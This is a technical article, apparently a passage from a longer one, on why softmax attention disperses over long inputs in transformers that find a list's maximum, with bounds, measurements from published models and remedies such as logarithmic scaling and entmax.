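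The *AlgZoo* networks that find the position of the second-largest number show how quickly it gets harder to estimate accuracy without sampling. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. Its decision depends on two coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹. From these coefficients, ARC's researchers calculate an error rate of one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to match that estimate. For the network with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers and is 98.5 per cent accurate, their estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling.

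The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. The researchers can say approximately what five of its 16 neurons compute. One stores the largest number before the latest one, and others compare the latest number with the largest of the earlier ones, in some cases leaving one of those out. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many strong connections to separate in this way. Using the same idea as the five neurons, the researchers built a network with 22 neurons by hand that is 99 per cent accurate.

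The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximations, and the researchers haven't dealt with the resulting error, which grows for more complex neurons. Sampling 10,000 inputs estimates this network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and the researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to match that efficiency without sampling.

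## Running the head on longer lists than it was trained on

Each accuracy figure and bound so far applies to lists of one length. A model without position vectors can run on much longer lists than it was trained on. A one-layer model gives each number the same attention score as it would in a shorter list, but softmax divides the same total weight among more tokens.

### The dispersion lemma

Veličković and colleagues prove that if the scores stay within a fixed spread, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Let $\Delta = s_{\max} - s_{\min}$ be the score spread. In the softmax fraction for token $k$, the top is at most $\exp(\beta s_{\max})$, and each of the $n$ terms at the bottom is at least $\exp(\beta s_{\min})$. Swapping the maximum and the minimum gives a lower limit in the same way, so

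$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\beta\Delta} \;\le\; w_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\beta\Delta}.$$

With $\beta$ and $\Delta$ fixed, both limits are constants divided by $n$, so even the top token's weight tends to zero.

We can tighten the upper limit by counting the top token's own term at the bottom of the fraction. The weight is then at most $e^{\beta\Delta}/(e^{\beta\Delta} + n - 1)$, which the top token reaches if all the others have the lowest score. Turned round, a leak of at most $\varepsilon$ requires

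$$\beta\Delta \;\ge\; \ln\frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

a bound that *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a paper on training language models, also proves. The right side is the scaled gap that guarantees such a leak, and no head can achieve one with a smaller scaled spread.

Researchers often measure dispersion by the entropy of the weights, which is at most $\ln n$. Since no weight exceeds $e^{\beta\Delta}/n$, the entropy is at least $\ln n - \beta\Delta$. The ratio of the entropy to $\ln n$ therefore tends to 1 as $n$ grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) defines complete dispersion by this limit.

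### Why a finite vocabulary limits the spread

In a one-layer model without position vectors, every attention score is an entry in the QK table, and the table doesn't grow with the list. So the hand-built head for the numbers 0 to 9 has a spread of at most 45 for a list of any length.

Veličković and colleagues extend this to transformers with any fixed number of layers. A finite vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, which fit inside a bounded region. A feed-forward layer is continuous, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another one. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of value vectors, which stay within the convex hull of those vectors, however many there are. The queries, keys and their dot products in every layer therefore stay within bounds that don't depend on $n$. By the lemma, every weight is below $\varepsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{\beta\Delta}/\varepsilon$.

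The theorem doesn't cover position vectors that grow without limit. For example, the head that attends to the latest token gives position $j$ a score of $j$, so its spread is $n-1$ and its leak stays small at any length. The theorem's assumptions also fail if the score scale grows with the list, or if a mask lets the head see only a fixed number of nearby tokens.

This result describes the limit as lists grow, and a list may have to be very long before it applies. For a spread of 45, the lemma's upper bound on a weight stays above 1 until the list has $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ tokens. But the lemma also applies to each list with its own spread, and a list of one 9 and many 8s has a spread of only 5.

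### From small weights to wrong answers

Lists of this kind also show why dispersion must eventually cause errors. For a list of one 9 and $n-1$ copies of 8, the head outputs $w\,v_9 + (1-w)\,v_8$, where $w$ is the weight on the 9. Once $w$ is too small to affect the result at the computer's numerical precision, the output is the same as for a list of only 8s. The two lists have different maxima, so the model must get at least one of them wrong.

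With a precision of $2^{-8}$, roughly that of bfloat16, the hand-built head reaches this point at about 37,800 tokens. With a copying OV circuit, it already fails at 150 tokens, as calculated earlier. Veličković and colleagues point out that the argument requires only that the top weight tends to zero, so it would still apply if that weight shrank more slowly than all the others, for example like $(\log n)/n$.

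Adding layers doesn't prevent the failure. The residual stream keeps the 9 at its own position, but a later head must copy it to the answer's position, and that head disperses too. Dispersion in one layer can also speed up dispersion in the next, because as a head's outputs approach a plain average, the vectors the next layer compares become more alike, which narrows its score spread. Veličković and colleagues show that without a residual stream or a causal mask, full dispersion in one layer leaves every later layer computing plain averages.

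These are worst-case lists, however, and on random lists a dispersed head can be right almost every time. In a list of a million random numbers from 0 to 63, each number appears about 15,600 times. A copying head with a scaled step of 1.236, the average in the max-of-4 models, gives each 63 only 0.0045 per cent of its attention, but the 63s together get 71 per cent, so the head answers correctly. As the list grows, the counts even out and this head's accuracy on random lists approaches 100 per cent, even though each individual weight goes to zero.

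A later component may also recover a weak signal. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) studied a set complement task and found that normalising an attention layer's output may reduce the harm from dispersion. Small weights alone therefore don't prove failure, because the result also depends on the readout and the other tokens' values.

### The max-retrieval experiment

Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on a task in which repeated maxima can't help. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and a random class, one of ten. The model has to name the class of the item with the highest priority, and a random guess is right 10 per cent of the time.

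A small feed-forward network first turns each item into a vector of 128 entries. One attention head then averages the items, and a second small network predicts the class from the average. The query is a random number unrelated to the answer. Training took 100,000 steps on batches of 128 lists, with 5 to 16 items per list. The priorities are real numbers, so the vocabulary isn't finite, but they stay between 0 and 1, so the scores are still bounded.

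The table gives the mean accuracy over ten random seeds. The last column is the expected difference between the two highest priorities, $1/(n+1)$.

| Items in the list | Accuracy | Expected lead of the highest priority |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 0.059 |
| 32 | 97.1% | 0.030 |
| 64 | 94.3% | 0.015 |
| 128 | 89.7% | 0.0078 |
| 256 | 81.3% | 0.0039 |
| 512 | 70.1% | 0.0019 |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 0.00098 |
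| 2,048 | 35.7% | 0.00049 |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 0.00024 |
| 8,192 | 15.7% | 0.00012 |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 0.00006 |

Plots show that the attention weights are sharp at 16 items and approach uniform as the list grows. The task also gets harder because the best item's lead shrinks. As with the evenly spaced values, the score scale would have to grow in proportion to $n$ to keep the leak constant. A smaller lead also makes the head more likely to give the wrong item the highest score.

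The error rates suggest that leaked attention isn't the whole explanation. If a head ranked every item correctly and its readout copied the classes evenly, one close competitor could never outweigh the best item. An error would need at least two close competitors from the same class, so while close competitors are rare, doubling the list would roughly quadruple the error rate. The measured rate only about doubles each time the list does, from 1.4 to 2.9, 5.7, 10.3 and 18.7 per cent. A single close competitor therefore seems to be enough to cause an error, either because the head ranks it first or because the readout favours its class.

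### Leaked attention or a wrong ranking

Both problems push accuracy towards chance, so accuracy can't tell them apart. The scores can. Consider two heads that both fail on the list 9, 8, 8:

| Problem | Score of 9 | Score of each 8 | Weight on 9, scale 1 | Weight on 9, scale 2 | Weight on 9, hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked attention | 4.5 | 4.0 | 45.2% | 57.6% | 100% |
| Wrong ranking | 4.0 | 4.5 | 23.3% | 15.5% | 0% |

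A larger score scale fixes the first head and makes the second worse. To diagnose a trained head, we can collect the lists it gets wrong and find the highest-scoring token in each. If that token isn't a maximum, the ranking is wrong. If it is, we put all the attention on it and run the rest of the model again. If the answer is now correct, attention leaking to other tokens caused the error. If the answer is still wrong, the error comes from the OV circuit or a later layer, as with the smallest numbers in the max-of-4 models.

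The max-retrieval model sometimes fails to give the best item the highest score. Veličković and colleagues collected lists where this happened and used them to fit a correction to the temperature. They warn that, because of these errors, switching a trained model to hard attention can lower its accuracy.

Language models show both problems at once. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. Training used 256 documents at a time, and the tests used up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. They measured attention in layer 19 of 28, where the model settles on the first digit of its answer:

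| Documents | Correct answers | At least one head scores the right document highest | Attention on the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 82.3% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.2% |

The last column is the median over the six heads that do the retrieving. The layer's output shrinks by only about a third between 500 and 10,000 documents, but most of it comes from the right document at 500 and from the wrong ones at 10,000.

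Changes in the scores contribute more to the collapse than the leaked attention that Gollapudi and colleagues blame, according to their own figures. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the ratio of attention on the right document to attention on everything else falls by a factor of about 2,800. The larger collection accounts for a factor of 20, if the new documents score like the old ones. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from the right document's score falling relative to the others. If only the length had changed, the right document's share of attention would have fallen from 82 to about 19 per cent, but it fell to 0.2 per cent.

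A second small model, SmolLM2-360M, showed the same pattern. Google's Gemini-3-flash, without any training on the task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent correct over the same range. Nobody outside Google can inspect its attention scores, so the cause of its decline is unknown.

An experiment with models of 345 million parameters comes closer to isolating the ranking problem. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models on texts of about 8,000 tokens (8K) and tested them on texts of up to 512K. In two of the architectures, Native Sparse Attention and HiLS, each query selects a fixed number of blocks of text, which limits how far attention can disperse. The accuracies are for finding one item hidden in a long text:

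| Architecture | Change in entropy, 8K to 64K | Accuracy at 8K | Accuracy at 32K | Accuracy at 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.64 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.31 | 89% | 25% | 0% |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The entropy of both sparse models is almost stable, but Native Sparse Attention stops finding the item while HiLS doesn't. Hu and colleagues traced the difference to how the models select blocks. Beyond the training length, Native Sparse Attention ranks a block with the required evidence first much less often, while the rate for HiLS hardly changes. Stable entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that a head works. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) notes that low entropy shows that attention is concentrated, but not that it is on the relevant tokens.

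With full attention, the entropy changed by more than the added length explains. If the new tokens' scores are distributed like the old ones, each doubling of the length adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the entropy, so the three doublings from 8K to 64K add 2.08. The measured change was 2.64, an average of absolute changes over all layers and heads, so the distribution of scores must also have changed in at least some heads.

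### Score spreads in Gemma

The list length at which dispersion starts to matter in a language model depends on the score spreads of its heads. Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread below 6 in both of Google's Gemma models, but individual heads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B.

With the average spread of 5.69, a head in Gemma 2B can put at most 6.9 per cent of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. The widest heads have far more room:

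| Score spread | Highest possible weight, 4,000 tokens | Highest possible weight, 1 million tokens | List length at which half the attention must leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 (average, 2B) | 6.9% | 0.03% | 297 |
| 14.78 (widest, 2B) | 99.8% | 72% | 2.6 million |
| 32.74 (widest, 7B) | almost 100% | almost 100% | 170 trillion |

The averages therefore don't show that Gemma lacks sharp heads. A model may need only a few sharp heads, and one with a spread of 32.74 could stay sharp on any text a computer could process.

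However, a head reaches these limits only if all the other tokens share the lowest score. If 4,000 scores follow a normal distribution and span 5.69, the highest is about 2.8 above the mean, and its token gets only about 0.3 per cent of the attention.

A wide spread in scores can also come from a token that has nothing to do with the task. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text, which acts as a sink for attention that isn't needed elsewhere. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) left this token out as an outlier when it compared the scores in a Llama model with a normal distribution. Measurements of spread meant to test whether a head can pick out a number should also leave it out.

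The spread of normally distributed scores isn't fixed. Vasylenko and colleagues note that the expected spread of $n$ independent scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ grows like $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. This is too slow to prevent dispersion, because the top score's lead over the average score grows like $\sqrt{\ln n}$ and would have to grow like $\ln n$ to keep the top token's weight constant.

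Veličković and colleagues also asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of sequences of different lengths. The entropy of the attention heads in its first layer rose as the sequences got longer. This is consistent with dispersion, but it doesn't show that any of those heads was used to find the maximum.

### Measurements in other language models

Most heads disperse more slowly than they would if the distribution of scores stayed fixed. In *SUS backprop*, Pankov and Harik (2025) counted how many tokens it takes to make up 90 per cent of a head's attention, averaged over 1,000 texts, in three OPT models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and in Mistral-7B. If each new token scored like the old ones, this number would grow in proportion to the length of the text. It grew almost in proportion in a few heads but more slowly in most, and in some it levelled off or fell. At around 2,000 tokens, the average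 in most layers was about 200, a tenth of the text. The lowest layers spread their attention most widely, and Mistral, the largest model, had the most concentrated attention overall.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models trained on sequences of different lengths and found that those trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every length tested, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. This fits the earlier calculation, in which longer training lists lead to a wider final gap.

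Some heads in very large models produce much higher scores than any in Gemma. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the highest attention scores passed 1,000 early in a test run of a 53-billion-parameter model. Scores that large can make training unstable, so in the final trillion-parameter model, the team shrank a head's query and key weights whenever its highest score exceeded 100. The scores quickly reached this cap and settled below it after about 30 per cent of the training steps. Only a few heads had such extreme scores.

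The spread is the highest score minus the lowest, so if the lowest score in such a head were near zero, a highest score of about 100 would give a spread of about 100. That would allow sharp attention over more than $10^{43}$ tokens. Dispersion on real texts would then depend on the gap between the right token's score and the next-highest scores.

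## Changing the attention so that it stays sharp

A head that ranks the tokens correctly but gives too much attention to the lower-scoring ones needs larger scaled gaps. If we know the maximum list length, we can multiply the query matrix by a constant large enough for that length, as Yang and colleagues do in the *Cookbook*. The other remedies adjust the attention for each list or replace softmax.

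### Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the length

Let $g$ be the smallest gap, and set the score scale to $\beta = c \ln n / g$ for some constant $c$. Then $e^{-\beta g} = n^{-c}$, so

$$S \le (n-1)\,n^{-c} < n^{1-c}.$$

With $c = 2$, $S$ is below $1/n$, so the leak shrinks as the list grows. With $c = 1$ the top token always keeps more than half of the attention. If $c$ is below 1, the bound grows with the list, and $n-1$ copies of the runner-up eventually take nearly everything. These are the leaks for such copies:

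| Tokens in the list | Fixed scaled gap of 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 8.3% | 53.6% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 0.98% | 62.0% |
| 1,000 | 87.1% | 0.10% | 67.9% |

A common version of the rule multiplies a trained model's scores by $\ln n / \ln n_{\text{train}}$, where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the training length. This keeps $c$ at its value from training. For the max-of-4 models, an average step of 1.236 at four tokens gives $c = 1.236/\ln 4 \approx 0.89$. With its scores scaled this way, an idealised copying head would find the maximum of every list of five numbers but fail on a list of six with five copies of the runner-up.

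The rule also fails if the gaps shrink as the list grows. In a list of evenly spaced values, the smallest gap is $1/(n-1)$, so the formula gives a scale of $c(n-1)\ln n$. A scale of $a \ln n$ with a constant $a$ gives the top token a weight of only about $a \ln n / n$, which tends to zero.

### Scalable-Softmax and its successors

Chiang and Cholak (2022) found in experiments that logarithmic scaling can help transformers with longer inputs, as Yang and colleagues report in their work on simulating hard attention. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) tested whether a language model would learn such a rule by itself. The 162-million-parameter model had a separate trainable scale factor for each number $n$ of visible tokens from 1 to 1,024. After training, the factors closely followed a curve of the form $a_1 \ln n + a_2$.

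Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies the scores by $s \ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. In the notation above, $c = sg$. As $n$ grows, the top token's weight tends to 1 if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than $1/s$. The weight tends to 0 if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is less than $1/s$. The change adds 144 parameters to the model and only requires multiplying each query by a number.

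Nakanishi trained the models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and adjusted their rotary encodings for longer texts without further training. At lengths up to about ten times the training length, models with Scalable-Softmax predicted text better than those with softmax and retrieved hidden facts reasonably accurately. Adding a constant to the factor, as the fitted curve suggests, improved the training loss but made the model worse on long texts. Replacing softmax after training hurt performance on short texts, but switching for the last eighth of training worked almost as well as using Scalable-Softmax throughout. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also found that Scalable-Softmax improves performance on longer texts with almost all the position encodings it tested.

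Released models use related rules. Qwen's language models multiply the scores by $\ln n / \ln n_{\text{train}}$ beyond the training length. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, applies a logarithmic factor to both queries and keys, so the scores grow like $(\ln n)^2$. *TabICLv2* (2026), an open model for making predictions from tables of data, also uses temperature scaling. Its developers preferred this to replacing softmax because the replacements don't work with FlashAttention, a widely used method of computing attention with little memory.

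### The critical rate

In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how fast the scale should grow in a simplified model. Each token has similarity 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token, so the gap is $1-\rho$. With a scale of $\gamma \ln n$, the behaviour changes at $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is the case $c = 1$ in our formula. Below this value, and without a residual stream, all tokens collapse to the same direction in one layer. Above it, each token attends only to itself and the layer no longer moves information between tokens. A max-finding head should be above the threshold, but the result shows why a language model can't make all its heads as sharp as possible.

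The logarithm comes from assuming that the gap stays fixed. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, instead draw the keys at random from a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Only keys whose scores are within about $1/\beta$ of the highest possible score compete for a significant share of the attention. Their expected number is of order $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$, which stays constant if the scale $\beta$ grows like $n^{2/(d-1)}$. That means growing like $n$ on an ordinary sphere ($d = 3$), as for evenly spaced values, and like $n^2$ on a circle ($d = 2$), as for the circular position encoding.

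In high dimensions, this power law grows more slowly than a logarithm at practical lengths. For $d = 64$, going from a thousand to a million keys raises the critical scale by 25 per cent, while $\ln n$ doubles. However, the relevant dimension is that of the region the keys occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of entries in a key.

Hayase and Karakida give a formula that covers all these cases. If $N(t)$ is again the number of wrong tokens with a gap of at most $t$, the critical scale is

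$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln(1 + N(t))}{t}.$$

One of the steps in their proof shows that $1 + S \le \beta/(\beta - \Lambda)$ for any scale above $\Lambda$. This gives a simple limit on the leak:

$$\text{leak} \le \frac{\Lambda}{\beta}.$$

Twice the critical scale keeps at least half of the attention on the top token. For small leaks, the limit overstates the scale needed. It gives 100 times the critical scale for a leak of 1 per cent, but about 6.6 times is enough for a long list of evenly spaced values.

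They also tested powers of the logarithm on Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on up to 8,192 tokens. The model predicted text best with a power of 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768. At the longer length, a power of 2.0 multiplies the scores by 1.33, while Qwen's own scaling multiplies them by 1.15. The critical scales they measured from the attention scores grew at similar rates, with powers of about 2.3 and 1.75.

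When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with trainable scale factors on a model of 124 million parameters, the best power was below 0.5. The two results may be compatible, since Nakanishi's curve includes a constant and theirs doesn't. If the constant is positive, a straight line in $\ln n$ looks like a power below 1.

One scaling rule is unlikely to suit every head. Vasylenko and colleagues trained separate scale factors for each head of a small language model. The resulting curves clearly differed, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly. *AdaRoPE* (2026) shows that the number of tokens a head effectively attends to also grows differently for different tasks.

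### What each remedy gives up under Hahn's limit

Hahn's limit on how much one token can change the output follows from dispersion. If we change one token in a list of $n$, the dispersion lemma bounds its weight at every other position by a constant divided by $n$, so the head's outputs there change only by order $1/n$. Later layers can amplify this change only by a bounded factor. In the next head's input, only the altered position can change by a large amount, and its weight is again of order $1/n$. The constant can be huge for a head with a wide score spread, so the limit may matter only for very long lists.

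Each of the four ways round the limit gives up a different assumption:

| Remedy | Assumption given up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger score scale | Softmax has the same scale at every length | More sensitivity to errors in the scores |
| Rounding | The number of weights doesn't depend on the length | Larger feed-forward layers or embeddings |
| Layer normalisation | No layer amplifies small differences without limit | More sensitivity to small errors |
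| Unbounded position vectors | Position vectors stay within a fixed range | Large entries that need more precision |

Layer normalisation is a weaker remedy in practice than in theory, because standard implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing. With the common value of 0.00001, layer normalisation can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most about 316. The number of weights in Brösamle and Eckstein's whole-number construction also grows, because its depth and width increase with the logarithm of the context length.

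Yang and colleagues prove that soft attention can exactly reproduce the decisions of a masked transformer in which each head selects a single token, with ties going to the leftmost or rightmost. A score scale of $n$ is enough if the position vectors contain $i/n$ and an entry that alternates between −1 and 1. The scale can also stay fixed if the position vectors contain $n$ as well. For operations that count tokens, their construction needs position entries as large as $n^2$ with scaling, or $n^3$ without.

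Their theorem for heads that share attention equally among tied tokens also has a form for any gap. If the smallest gap at length $n$ is $\gamma(n)$ and the embeddings' entries are at most $x_{\max}(n)$, a scale of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(n)} \ln \frac{n\, x_{\max}(n)}{\gamma(n)}$$

is enough to approximate the transformer with the same weights. For a constant gap and bounded embeddings, this is the logarithmic rule. Some published constructions have gaps of order $1/n^3$, though, which calls for a scale of about seven billion for a thousand tokens, even before the constant factor.

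### Choosing the temperature from the entropy

Logarithmic scaling depends only on the length and treats a list with a clear winner like one with many close competitors. Veličković and colleagues instead calculate the softmax weights once, measure their entropy $H$, and use it to choose a new scale:

$$\beta = -1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4.$$

They applied the correction only where it sharpened the attention. They fitted the polynomial to the wrongly ranked lists they had collected, using for each list the temperature that maximised the best item's weight.

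These lists also show why a temperature of zero can reduce accuracy. The weight of a token with score $s_k$ rises with $\beta$ as long as $s_k$ is above the attention-weighted average score, and falls afterwards. Suppose a wrong item scores highest, the right item is 0.1 behind, and 100 others are 1 behind:

| Score scale | Weight on the right item |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 6.8 | 31.3% |
| 20 | 11.9% |
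| Hard attention | 0% |

The best scale here is $\ln 900 \approx 6.8$. At that scale a later layer may still recover the right answer, whereas hard attention removes the item completely.

In the max-retrieval experiment, adaptive temperature improved a trained model without changing its weights. These are averages over ten random seeds:

| Items in the list | Softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
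| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains are statistically significant from 64 items upwards, but they recover little of the lost accuracy. With the published coefficients, the polynomial never exceeds about 2.4, while the best item's expected lead shrinks by a factor of 60 between 16 and 1,024 items. The polynomial also falls back to 1 at an entropy of about 5.9, the entropy of equal attention on about 380 tokens. The dispersion lemma still applies because the correction is bounded. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc.

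They also tried it on Gemma 2B with CLRS-Text, a benchmark of thirty classic algorithms in text form. Adding the correction only after training didn't work well, partly because many numbers span several tokens and a head shouldn't focus on just one of those tokens. Using it during fine-tuning as well improved the model's results on nearly all thirty algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose long texts go well beyond the range used to fit the polynomial. The method needs a second softmax, but this can be computed with FlashAttention's memory-saving approach.

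### Weights that can be exactly zero

Sparsemax replaces the exponential by a cut-off:

$$w_j = \max(0,\ \beta s_j - \tau),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is chosen so that the weights add up to one. If the runner-up's scaled gap is at least 1, the top token gets all the attention, however long the list is. For a smaller scaled gap $\beta g$ and $n-1$ copies of the runner-up, the top token's weight is

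$$w_{\text{top}} = \beta g + \frac{1 - \beta g}{n},$$

which never falls below $\beta g$. A scaled gap of ½ is therefore enough for a copying head at any length, where softmax needs more than $\ln(n-1)$.

Entmax is a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax, with a parameter $\alpha$:

$$w_j = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)\beta s_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

$\alpha$-entmax approaches softmax as $\alpha$ goes to 1 and equals sparsemax at $\alpha = 2$. The top token gets all the attention once its scaled lead reaches $1/(\alpha-1)$, which is 2 for the common choice of $\alpha = 1.5$. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that adding tokens with low enough scores leaves all existing weights unchanged, which is impossible with softmax.

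Shrinking gaps are still a problem for sparsemax. In the evenly spaced list of 1,000 values with a scale of 15, sparsemax attends to 12 tokens and gives the top one 16.6 per cent of the attention, compared with 1.5 per cent under softmax. The scale has to reach 999 before the top token gets all the attention, so the required scale still grows in proportion to $n$.

A fixed threshold can also exclude tokens that matter. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by $1 + b(\ln n)^{\gamma}$, where each head calculates $b$ and $\gamma$ from the token that supplies the query. A negative $\gamma$ makes the factor fall with length, which can offset the growing spread of random scores. They compared this adaptive entmax with the other functions on small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, and on language models with 420 million parameters trained on 2,048 tokens:

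| Task | Test length | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | Entmax | Adaptive entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 128 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sorting | 256 | 0% | 0% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Reversing a sequence | 256 | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Looking up values by key | 65,536 | 3.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Finding a hidden item, easier test | 16,384 | 0.8% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| Finding a hidden item, harder test | 8,192 | 0% | 14.8% | 7.2% | 25.4% |

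Attention weights of exactly zero help with sorting, while logarithmic scaling alone does not. All the methods fail completely at sorting 512 tokens. On the easier hidden-item test, Scalable-Softmax, which uses logarithmic scaling, does far better than plain entmax, which produces exact zeros. On a copying task at 4,096 tokens, Scalable-Softmax also beats adaptive entmax, by 95.8 to 86.6 per cent. On max retrieval with 4,096 items, adaptive entmax stayed above 60 per cent, much better than softmax or adaptive temperature in the same comparison.

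Entmax needs its own fast implementation, which *TabICLv2* avoids. Entmax also gives tokens below its threshold zero weight, so their scores get no gradient. If the head wrongly excludes the maximum early in training, it can't learn to correct that score from the same list.

### Attention without normalisation

The weights of linear and sigmoid attention don't have to add up to one, so extra tokens don't reduce the existing weights. Veličković and colleagues note that this avoids dispersion but makes it much harder to rank items. Sigmoid attention, for example, turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. For the same query, an 8 therefore gets the same weight whether it is the largest item in the list or the list also contains a 9.

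Keeping the exponentials but removing the denominator doesn't help a copying head either, because the denominator doesn't affect which output logit is largest. The hand-built head with a step of 5 would still fail at 150 tokens.

Stick-breaking attention goes through the tokens from the latest to the earliest and gives each a share of the attention that is left. Earlier tokens can't take weight from later ones, so it suits a head that must attend to the latest match. To find a maximum anywhere in the list, the head would first need a flag on each token, such as "largest so far".

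### Choosing a remedy by gap profile

Applying the formula for $\Lambda$ to the gap profiles shows how fast the scale has to grow for each:

| Scores below the maximum | Critical scale | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps of $g$, no repeats | $\ln 2 / g$ | A constant scale |
| Many tokens at a fixed gap $g$ | $\ln n / g$ | Logarithmic scaling with $c$ above 1, or entmax |
| Normally distributed, standard deviation $\sigma$ | about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}/\sigma$ | Scaling like $\sqrt{\ln n}$ |
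| Evenly spaced between 0 and 1 | $(n-1)\ln 2$ | Scaling like $n$, if the ranking is reliable |
| Positions on one circle | of order $n^2$ | A different position encoding |

For evenly spaced or random real values, $\beta$ may not need to grow rapidly with $n$ if the model only has to output the maximum as a number. The error is then at most $\ln n/\beta$, so growing $\beta$ in proportion to $\ln n$ keeps the error under a fixed limit, even when most of the attention goes to items other than the maximum.

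To choose a remedy for a trained head, we can record its attention scores at several list lengths and calculate $\Lambda$ for each list. Exact ties at the top make $\Lambda$ infinite, so Hayase and Karakida leave those lists out. For a head that copies the maximum, we can instead count the tied tokens as one. We should also count and leave out the lists in which the highest-scoring token isn't a maximum. If most of the errors come from these lists, the scores themselves need retraining.
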